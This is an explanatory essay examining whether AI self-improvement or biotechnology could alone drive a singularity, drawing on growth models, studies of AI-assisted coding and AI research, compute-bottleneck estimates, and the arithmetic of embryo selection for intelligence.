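In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones build Baumol's idea into models of automation. Output requires many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. Discovering new ideas requires its own tasks. The paper distinguishes two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, while in a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

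| What machines can do | Elasticity between tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All the work of making goods, while technology keeps improving | Any | Type I explosion |
| All the work of finding ideas, if each idea makes further ones easier to find | Any | Type II explosion |
| Enough of the work of making goods and finding ideas, but not all | 1 | Type II explosion |
| Some of the work, with people still doing the rest | Below 1 | No explosion |

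For the third row, let α be the share of goods-making tasks that machines do and β the share of research tasks. Let η be the power to which the stock of ideas raises output, and φ the power to which it raises the rate of discovery. The condition for an explosion is:

$$\frac{\eta\,\beta}{(1-\alpha)(1-\phi)} > 1$$

If η is 1 and machines do half of each kind of work, an explosion needs φ to be above 0. If φ is −1, so that ideas get harder to find as they accumulate, machines have to do more than two-thirds of each. (Jones has since marked a step in the published proof as wrong, but the economist Philip Trammell supplied a correct one.)

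The fourth row is the bottleneck argument. One simulation begins with people doing every task, and each year machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks. Automation approaches 100 per cent, yet growth settles at a steady rate and people still receive about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them have become so valuable.

Aghion and colleagues also consider an elasticity above 1. In that case, accumulating machines would be enough to cause explosive growth without new automation. People have accumulated capital for centuries without this happening, which is a good reason to doubt that the economy-wide elasticity is above 1. A particular pair of inputs could still replace each other easily.

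Full automation would not guarantee a singularity either. Good ideas may run out, and Aghion and colleagues remark that AI may make researchers better at finding ideas without changing which ideas there are to find. Natural laws also limit some essential inputs. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits further gains. Economic growth did not accelerate despite the progress in computing.

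### Faster coding, slower releases

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI has advanced especially far there and programmers leave records of each stage of their work. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, to agents that carry out whole tasks unsupervised.

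With all the tools together, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes) and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests (changes submitted for review). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues fit their production model to this pattern and get an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. They also found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months.

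A bottleneck may not explain all of this drop. AI may write longer code for the same job, and one release can contain more than another. The estimate of 0.25 also depends on the model being right. Still, flat app usage makes it hard to argue that there is a huge hidden gain in value from the releases, at least in consumer apps.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a single company more closely. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their accepted pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the baseline. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the company, the paper estimates the gain from AI at about 1.46 times.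 Developers chose when to start using the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Review became the bottleneck because pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but this measure is too crude to reveal slower damage. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so most firms would probably gain less.

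### Can people get around the slow steps?

The most obvious reply to the bottleneck argument is that people reorganise their work, as in the company's response. The formula for the limit assumes that the slow input stays fixed, but workers can move to where they are needed. Suppose that half of a company's staff write code and half review it, and that the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks is 0.5. If AI can write unlimited code without human help and the writers have nothing else to do, output at most doubles. If all the writers become reviewers, it at most quadruples. The gain from moving them happens only once, and then reviewing limits output again.

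Adding researchers also has limits. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results. A million AI researchers cannot do all the steps of a project at once if each step depends on the one before. The article still concludes that automating research would probably produce an explosion.

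Replacing the slow step is more promising. If computer simulation could replace nine-tenths of the ten-day experiment, the possible gain would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. How much simulation can replace depends on how well researchers already understand what they are simulating. They can test a bridge design on a computer because they know the mechanics, but they may need real experiments to discover a drug's side effects. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has listed such limits for AI-driven biology, which a later section covers.

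AI might also automate the slow steps later. In the slides for *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) quote a forecast that automated AI engineers would end up "solving all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything". This may be right, but it assumes that more intelligence would remove the bottlenecks. More intelligence could help with a shortage of good robot designs, but it would not shorten a test that requires waiting for a material to age, unless someone finds a valid substitute for the test.

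Some historical evidence supports this reply. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Past growth has depended largely on automating one human task after another. The estimate is shaky, though, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

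Economists disagree about how fast growth could become. Jones and Tonetti's model produces economic growth of only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy progress like the computer industry, the same model reaches infinite income in about 2060, once machines have taken over the last human tasks. So even a model built around weak links can produce a singularity. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13 per cent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

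*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds much faster growth, using a model in which fields of research help one another and extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. In the model, bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. The paper therefore differs from Jones and Tonetti mainly on how quickly the weak links disappear, and neither side has direct evidence about that. The simulation also does not test software alone, since it includes some automation in other sectors.

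### Intelligence can run away without output

An intelligence explosion could happen without an explosion in economic output. Aghion and colleagues model this by separating mental tasks from physical ones and letting an AI improve its own ability at the mental ones. Under the right conditions, that ability goes to infinity. If physical tasks are essential and do not improve, output may rise only modestly. If the AI can also speed up innovation in physical tasks without limit, output explodes too.

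Slow economic growth would therefore be poor evidence against an intelligence explosion, since a superintelligence could exist for years before the new factories it needed were built. Charles Jones, who worked on both weak-link models, argues in an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that AI will add only modestly to growth in the medium term. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that he still accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly.

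Bottlenecks may delay the benefits of AI more than its risks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that large economic gains require machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, but someone can do great harm by breaking just one. His example is a person who uses an AI with superhuman programming ability to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### What this means for "alone"

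One technology could start a singularity even if the bottleneck argument is right. AI, for example, could improve robots, factories and power supplies until they no longer held it back. Every field might eventually have to accelerate, but the first to do so could cause the others to follow.

The argument is a more serious objection to the claim that one technology has a *closed loop*. The loop cannot keep accelerating if it needs something from a technology that advances only at its present rate and the elasticity of substitution is below 1. But the slow input has to be part of the loop itself. A shortage of nurses, for example, may hold back the economy without slowing the design of better AI. For AI research, the obvious candidate is computing power, and researchers disagree about whether it would be a bottleneck, as the next section describes.

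Even a loop that meets both conditions could produce a very large gain before it slowed down. If the slow input has a weight of 1 per cent and the elasticity is 0.5, research can become up to a hundred times as fast. A century's worth of research in a year would count as a singularity if the term means progress too fast for people to understand, but not if it means progress that keeps accelerating.

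The argument is about what a technology needs from other fields, not how it affects them, so it has no bearing on whether a singularity would stay *contained* in one field.

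## Can artificial intelligence do it alone?

AI could more plausibly improve itself than most technologies could. Much of the work of improving it is thinking and writing code, which AI systems can already do to some extent. But AI also improves because engineers design better chips and factories make more of them, so whether AI could produce a singularity alone depends largely on how far software could improve without better hardware.

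### Software, chips and factories

Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops, each involving more of the rest of industry than the one before.

In the software loop, AI systems do all the research and engineering at a company such as OpenAI. They improve the training methods, the data and the techniques for getting more out of a finished model. The company uses these improvements to train a better AI system, which does the next round of research. The chips stay the same throughout. AI could also improve a finished model in some ways without a new training run.

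In the chip technology loop, AI systems also do the intellectual work at semiconductor firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Better chips allow better AI, or more copies of it, and the improved or additional AI systems design still better chips. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but at recent growth rates they would need about a year to print as many chips as already exist.

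In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials, build the factories and run them. The extra chips allow more capable AI, which designs better robots to build more factories.

| Loop | Whose work AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop sustains acceleration by itself | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI researchers | About three months, to train a model | About 50% | 12–13 orders of magnitude |
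| Chip technology | Chip researchers | Many months, to print new chips | About 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Everyone who builds and runs chip factories | Years, to build new factories | About 80% | About 5 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The last column measures "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Davidson and colleagues give the software figure as 13 in their summary and 12 in their analysis. They assume that training the first AI as good as the best human experts takes about 10²⁹ calculations, while a human brain does about 10²⁴ while learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore provide five orders of magnitude, and they guess that another seven might be possible. To provide the six for chip technology, chips would have to approach a physical limit on energy efficiency. The current kind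 of chip could provide only about two. The five for production are based on energy captured on Earth, and capturing all the sun's output would add nine.

The percentages apply only after AI has taken over all the work in a loop, and they ignore regulation and conflict. Hardware gets a higher figure than software because doubling all the inputs to hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Production gets the highest figure because robots that can build everything robots need can at least copy themselves. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent if the software and chip technology loops run together and about 90 per cent if all three do, so the odds improve as AI relies more on other industries.

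Only the software loop is strictly "AI alone". The chip technology loop needs no robots, but it does need cooperation along a supply chain that runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The production loop needs mines, power stations, building sites and advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly. It also needs permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues mention that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If an explosion needed all three loops, AI might do the work, but most of heavy industry would have to expand too.

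Davidson and colleagues find three scenarios fairly plausible. In a gradual one, software and chip design are not enough, and progress accelerates only slowly as factories multiply. In a bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold, then slows down until the hardware loops take over. AI alone would then have started a singularity but could not finish it. In a rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips. They consider a takeoff lasting only minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because training a model takes time and computing power is limited.

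A software loop that cannot accelerate on a fixed stock of chips might still produce rapid progress on a growing one. The first section's test assumes that other technologies keep improving at their present rate, and Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Suppose that the number of AI researchers grows with both software efficiency and computing capacity, and that nothing else limits research. The formula from the second section then implies that software efficiency eventually doubles r/(1 − r) times for every doubling of capacity. That is once if r is 0.5, and four times, or about once every two months, if r is 0.8. The growth would be exponential rather than accelerating. It would last only as long as the chip industry kept up its pace, but it might still be too fast for people to understand.

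### Where the estimate of 1.2 comes from

Nobody has observed an AI system doing all of its own research, so researchers estimate r from growth rates while humans did the research. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power required to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, which means efficiency tripled. They assume that research effort also tripled each year. Because efficiency and effort grew at the same rate, r is 1.

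Other estimates of efficiency growth give quite different answers. In the table, research effort triples each year and only the gain in efficiency varies. "Pretraining" is the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining, the largest models | 0.8 |
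| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | The whole training process | 1.1 |
| 10 times | The whole training process | 2.1 |

Davidson and colleagues report that work by the research organisation Epoch AI across several areas of AI gives values from 0.8 to 3.5. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, reached the central estimate of 1.2 and the range of 0.4 to 3.6 after allowing for progress other than efficiency and making other adjustments. Their figure is for doublings of *thinking* alone, whereas past progress also used growing amounts of computing power.

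Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are less convinced. Their own estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) lie on both sides of 1, and they consider the available measures of research inputs and outputs very imperfect. One reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that the formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence.

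This criticism seems fair, though Davidson and colleagues do not claim much certainty for the figure. They give the software loop a 50 per cent chance of a runaway, which is roughly what one would expect from a central estimate slightly above 1 with such a wide range. A reader who saw only the 1.2 would think a runaway more likely than that.

### Can thinking replace computing power?

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips. A million AI researchers might have plenty of ideas but only enough computing power to try a few of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turn this objection into a mathematical condition. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, $K$ the computing power for research and $L$ the amount of thinking that goes into it. Efficiency improves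 at the rate:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\phi}\,F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

The function $F$ combines computing power and thinking into research effort. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers get in one another's way. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. Once AI can replace human researchers, $L$ grows in proportion to $A$, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If $K$ stays fixed, the condition for a software explosion depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and thinking:

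| Elasticity | Condition for a software explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of computing power |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |

The condition in the top row is the same as r > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ). For example, if λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, r is 1.2. With these values, an explosion occurs if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, it occurs only if computing power has a weight of less than one-sixth. If σ is below 1, no explosion occurs, because that would require φ to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ that high fairly implausible, since it would mean a fixed team of humans could also produce an explosion.

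They then estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more computing power per researcher. The companies did, and the resulting estimate is 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

But the models also grew enormously over those years. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model, the computing power needed for each experiment grows too. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, and found a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

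So the same 27 yearly observations support both sides, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues quote a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would not bias the results if it stayed the same every year, but a changing ratio could bias both results badly.

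People who doubt the bottleneck argue that better researchers waste fewer experiments because they can choose more promising ideas, design tests more carefully and learn from small models instead of large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, being good at extrapolating from small experiments does not affect whether an explosion happens unless that ability keeps improving as AI improves. Whether it would keep improving seems to be the crucial question, and the elasticities for 2014 to 2024 cannot answer it because humans did the extrapolating in those years.

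Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that assuming a fixed stock of chips understates the case for a software explosion, since the stock is growing. It also notes that a model in which thinking alone drives progress overstates the case if experiments need computing power that better software does not reduce.

There is also a problem with the final product. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research by Gundlach and others which found that software improvements have helped large models much more than small ones. They illustrate an extreme version with the formula:

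$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here $C$ is the AI's capability, $A$ the quality of its software and $T$ the computing power used to train it. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ above 100 adds nothing until the company can afford a larger training run. Real AI is unlikely to have such a sharp cut-off, but a milder one could still stop a software explosion early and would make small experiments a worse guide to large models.

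Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could randomly give some teams extra researchers and others extra computing power, then compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. Until someone collects evidence like this, the computing-power objection is a good reason to doubt a software explosion but not to rule one out.

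### Is the loop running yet?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much its AI model, Claude, contributes to the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, at which AI finds a problem, solves it and applies the solution without any human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

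This is a very large change in six months, but the method has an obvious weakness, since Anthropic used its own product to grade that product. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic drew up about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

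Even an accurate index would measure how much work AI leads, not how much faster research goes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula that helps to show the difference. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and people have to do the rest, the most research that $L$ human researchers can achieve, even with unlimited computing power, is equivalent to the output of this many researchers without AI:

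$$\overline{R} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Here σ is the elasticity between tasks and is below 1. The limit is higher than in the simplest bottleneck model because people can all move to the tasks that AI cannot do. If σ were 0.5 and Claude needed no supervision for the 26 per cent of work that it leads, research could go at most 1.8 times as fast. This leaves out Claude's help with other tasks, which may be considerable, as it at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work. With the same σ, the limit rises to 100 times when AI can do 90 per cent of tasks and 10,000 times at 99 per cent. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal before it became fully automatic.

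METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility in its February risk report. METR also thought a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

Other company figures show AI doing much more of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that AI systems scored about 20 per cent in 2024 on a benchmark for reproducing the results of published research, and reached the top of it fifteen months later. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that the programmer Willison (2026) describes. However, a company can spend a lot on agents without getting an equal amount of research in return. The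 Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the constraint at Anthropic.

Tests of AI working without people have had less dramatic results. METR used a public contest in which programmers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Their 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, with each further 1 per cent costing very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the agents' contributions so far as small. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. A better model may be able to make harder improvements, though.

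Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to find out whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Their calculation works as follows:

1. They take r to be 1, so AI progress can accelerate with no other growing inputs only if doubling software efficiency more than doubles research effort.
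2. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to an AI model's score.
3. For 4.5 points to double research effort, each point has to raise it by about 15 per cent.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was unclear.
5. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point.

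At 9 per cent, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, although the loops appear to be getting stronger. Claude would have had to make research nearly twelve times as productive to reach the threshold over those 16 points.

The figure of 9 per cent is probably too high, because the engineers are likely to have overestimated their gains and faster engineering does not speed up the experiments. However, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough if r were above about 1.8, and one of the estimates of efficiency growth in the earlier table implies an r of 2.1. The effect may also be much stronger in the latest models than the average over 16 points. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run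 coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe its calibration as very loose. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise warns that people may find it hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI is speeding up AI research substantially, but people and additional chips still drive much of the progress.

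### Is AI one domain?

AI is arguably one technology because the same basic method, training a large network on a lot of data, produces systems that can write code, prove theorems and design chips. Whether a loop is closed depends on which technologies have to improve, so for that question it makes sense to count AI software as one technology and chips as another. Calling an AI singularity a one-domain path may still seem odd to someone who thinks of a "domain" as a subject, such as medicine or materials science, because AI is more like a supply of labour for every field than a field of its own.

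Even so, Davidson and colleagues call their division into three loops natural but somewhat arbitrary. They could have separated generating data from improving algorithms, or chip design from the basic materials science behind it.

In a blog post from before the era of large language models, Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital currency, doubted that AI would ever be general. He accepted that computers help to improve computers and that the resulting growth can look exponential, or faster, for a time. But he argued that people have always automated intelligence in small pieces, first arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Each piece grew rapidly for a time, and intelligence in general did not grow with it. He also argued that a modern economy rewards extreme specialisation, so even if somebody built a general intelligence, specialised machines would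 easily beat it in the market.

Szabo is right about some tasks, such as arithmetic, which a calculator will always do with fewer resources than a language model. But a system does not need a specialised design to do a specialised job. Surgeons and lawyers have the same kind of brain and differ mainly in their training. A company can likewise train one general model and adapt copies of it to many jobs, which spreads the enormous cost of training. A general system can also build the specialised tools that outperform it. Szabo thought that an encyclopedia's worth of human knowledge was almost meaningless to a computer, but language models, which learn from such text, have made that part of his argument largely out of date.

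Even a specialised AI could improve at a runaway pace in AI research, since an ability doesn't have to be general to amplify itself. But Szabo also argued that machine learning works well only where people can simulate the problem accurately, so he expected large gains in areas such as electronic circuits and small ones in most of the real world. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect faster progress in software, games and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check an answer, than in messier fields. This unevenness is one of the better reasons to expect an AI runaway to be narrow at first.

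His example of programs that evolve better program-evolving programs is even more relevant. He considered the method useless because the only way to find out how well such a program works is to run it. AI researchers have the same difficulty with new training methods, which is why their experiments use so many chips.

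## Can biotechnology do it alone by making people smarter?

The proposed loop for biotechnology is much like the one for AI. Advances in genetics produce more intelligent people, some of whom become geneticists and improve genetics further. The main difference is that, in most versions, these people have to grow up before they can do research.

A commenter in *SRG 4*, an online reading group's discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, applied Good's argument about machines to people by replacing "ultraintelligent machine" with "ultraintelligent person". In this version, such a person could produce even better people. Other readers doubted that cleverness would be enough. One pointed out that a wasp could far surpass all other wasps and still be unable to build a simple computing machine. Another noted that somebody well above von Neumann's level would still lack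 the time to master every field.

Biotechnology has one advantage, which is that biology already produces intelligence. In *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, a post to a science-fiction newsgroup, Damien Sullivan (2005) argues that people may reasonably doubt AI or nanotechnology but can hardly doubt this route. Genes build the brain, and genetic differences account for much of the variation in IQ, so changing the right genes should have some effect even if nobody knows how. This is a good argument that biotechnology can raise intelligence, but it does not show that one gain would lead to a larger one. Sullivan suspects that smarter minds would also be more complex, and might need all their extra ability just to achieve another increase of the same size.

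In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) gives the fullest defence of a biological runaway. Even he thinks that choosing children's genes would not be enough, because gains from one generation to the next would take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years, which is "not a Biosingularity". He relies instead on adults editing their own genes. So far, however, choosing embryos is the only one of these methods that parents can buy.

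### Choosing among embryos

In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and transfer an embryo to the womb. If there are several embryos, a laboratory can read the DNA of each one and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. Embryo selection for intelligence means transferring the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is:

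$$\text{gain} = i \times R \times \sigma$$

- $i$ is how far the best of $N$ embryos is expected to be above the average score, in standard deviations (a measure of spread);
- $R$ is the correlation between the score and the trait among siblings;
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the trait among siblings.

For ten embryos, $i$ is 1.54. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the whole population but only about 10.6 among siblings. If $R$ is 0.3, the average gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6, or about 5 points. The score would then explain 9 per cent of the variance among siblings, so the chosen child could easily turn out less intelligent than one of the others would have been.

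| Embryos | $i$ | Gain if R = 0.3 | Gain if R = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2 points | 3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8 points | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10 points | 20 points |

The last column is based on *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis that uses the science of 2016 and 2017. It estimates that common genetic variants can explain more than 33 per cent of the variance in intelligence scores. A perfect genetic score built from those variants would have an $R$ of about 0.57, the square root of 0.33. The analysis therefore estimates that parents could gain at most 9 points by choosing the best of ten embryos with such a score.

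The gain rises slowly with the number of embryos. A clinic would need a hundred times as many embryos to raise the gain from 5 points to 10. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, conclude that embryo selection on its own may have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years, though larger effects could accumulate over several generations.

Real IVF patients would gain less than the table suggests. The online analysis estimated that using the best score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would add about 3 points. But some embryos are abnormal, some do not survive freezing and thawing, and many do not lead to a birth. When the analysis allowed for such losses in two groups of real patients, the expected gains fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points.

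In a peer-reviewed 2019 study, geneticists modelled a typical IVF cycle and also estimated a small gain, about 2.5 IQ points, with wide uncertainty. They then examined real families with up to 20 children. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families, even though height is much easier to measure than intelligence.

Scores have improved since then, according to the companies that sell them. *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, an enthusiastic magazine article by Emil Kirkegaard, reports that a score from the start-up Herasight explains 16 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability in the UK Biobank, a large British medical database. That implies an $R$ of 0.4. If the same figure applied among siblings, the best of ten would gain 6.5 points. Such scores often predict less well among siblings, because they partly reflect differences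 between families in upbringing and ancestry. Herasight reports that its score also improved on earlier ones when tested within families, but independent researchers need to confirm the result.

*How to Make Superbabies*, a February 2025 article by advocates of genetic enhancement, gives a gain of about 12 points from selecting the best of 500 embryos. This implies an $R$ of roughly 0.37, close to the company's figure. The difficulty is getting 500 embryos, since IVF patients usually have only a handful.

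Parents also want things other than a high IQ. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how Herasight and another firm, Genomic Prediction, combine disease risks into an overall score for health or longevity. Herasight claims that most customers gain one to four years of healthy life. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly, discusses why most parents do not just pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. If parents weigh intelligence against health, the average gain in intelligence will be smaller than the formula predicts. British law also limits selection by allowing clinics to test embryos only for approved medical conditions, while the United States has no federal ban on choosing by predicted IQ.

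### What would smarter geneticists improve?

For the loop to run away, the extra intelligence of one generation has to increase the gain in the next. The formula shows why ordinary embryo selection is unlikely to meet this condition. Smarter geneticists could improve $R$, but it cannot exceed 1, and scores based only on common variants would keep it well below that. They could find ways to create more embryos, but even a million would raise $i$ only to 4.9. They could do little about $\sigma$, which depends largely on how much the embryos of one couple differ genetically. Once the scores were nearly as good as they could be, each generation would gain about as much as the last, so intelligence would rise at a steady rate at best.

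It would also rise slowly. If each generation takes 25 years and gains 5 points, a rise of 50 points takes 250 years.

Average IQ scores have already risen faster than that without genetic selection. For much of the twentieth century they rose by about 3 points per decade, or 7.5 points per generation, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The rise also reached whole populations, not just children conceived by IVF. Psychologists disagree about how much of it was a real increase in intelligence, so the comparison is rough. Still, in a 1998 reply to Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that scores had improved steadily without accelerating.

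Hanson argues more broadly that people tend to make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so extra years of schooling eventually add less. Computers made engineers much more capable for decades, but Moore's law did not speed up, because chips also became harder to design. He therefore expects a single increase in intelligence to cause a single jump in output, after which growth need not be any faster than before.

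These examples are good evidence that greater ability does not automatically lead to a runaway. They are weaker evidence about very large increases in ability, since neither schooling nor computers produced people far outside the normal human range. Embryo selection would not do so quickly either, so supporters of the biological route look for ways to make much larger changes at once.

### Many generations in a laboratory

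One proposal is iterated embryo selection, which Shulman described in its present form in 2009. *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference article on an effective-altruism website, explains that it would fit several generations of selection into a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. A laboratory makes embryos from several couples and chooses those with the highest scores.
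2. It takes stem cells from the chosen embryos and grows them into eggs and sperm.
3. It combines eggs and sperm from different families to make new embryos, and chooses the best of those.
4. It repeats the cycle until the scores are high enough, then a doctor transfers an embryo to a womb.

Suppose each cycle of embryo selection takes six months and adds 5 IQ points. Ten cycles would take five years and add 50 points, more than three standard deviations. The real gain would almost certainly be smaller, because each cycle uses up some of the genetic variation that selection needs. The genetic scores also become less reliable as the embryos become less like the people whose data researchers used to develop the scores.

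Parents would also have to accept a more distant genetic relationship to the child. If embryos from eight couples were used, each couple would contribute on average only an eighth of the child's genes. Using embryos from one couple throughout would avoid this but would cause severe inbreeding.

The main technical obstacle is producing the eggs and sperm. In 2016 Japanese researchers grew mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in the laboratory, and some of those eggs developed into healthy pups. Human eggs are harder to grow, partly because they need to mature among special supporting cells. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University made human eggs by putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs. About 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs developed for roughly six days, and those embryos had abnormal chromosomes. According to the reference article, the median forecast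 on the prediction website Metaculus for the first birth of a baby from stem-cell eggs or sperm was 2036.

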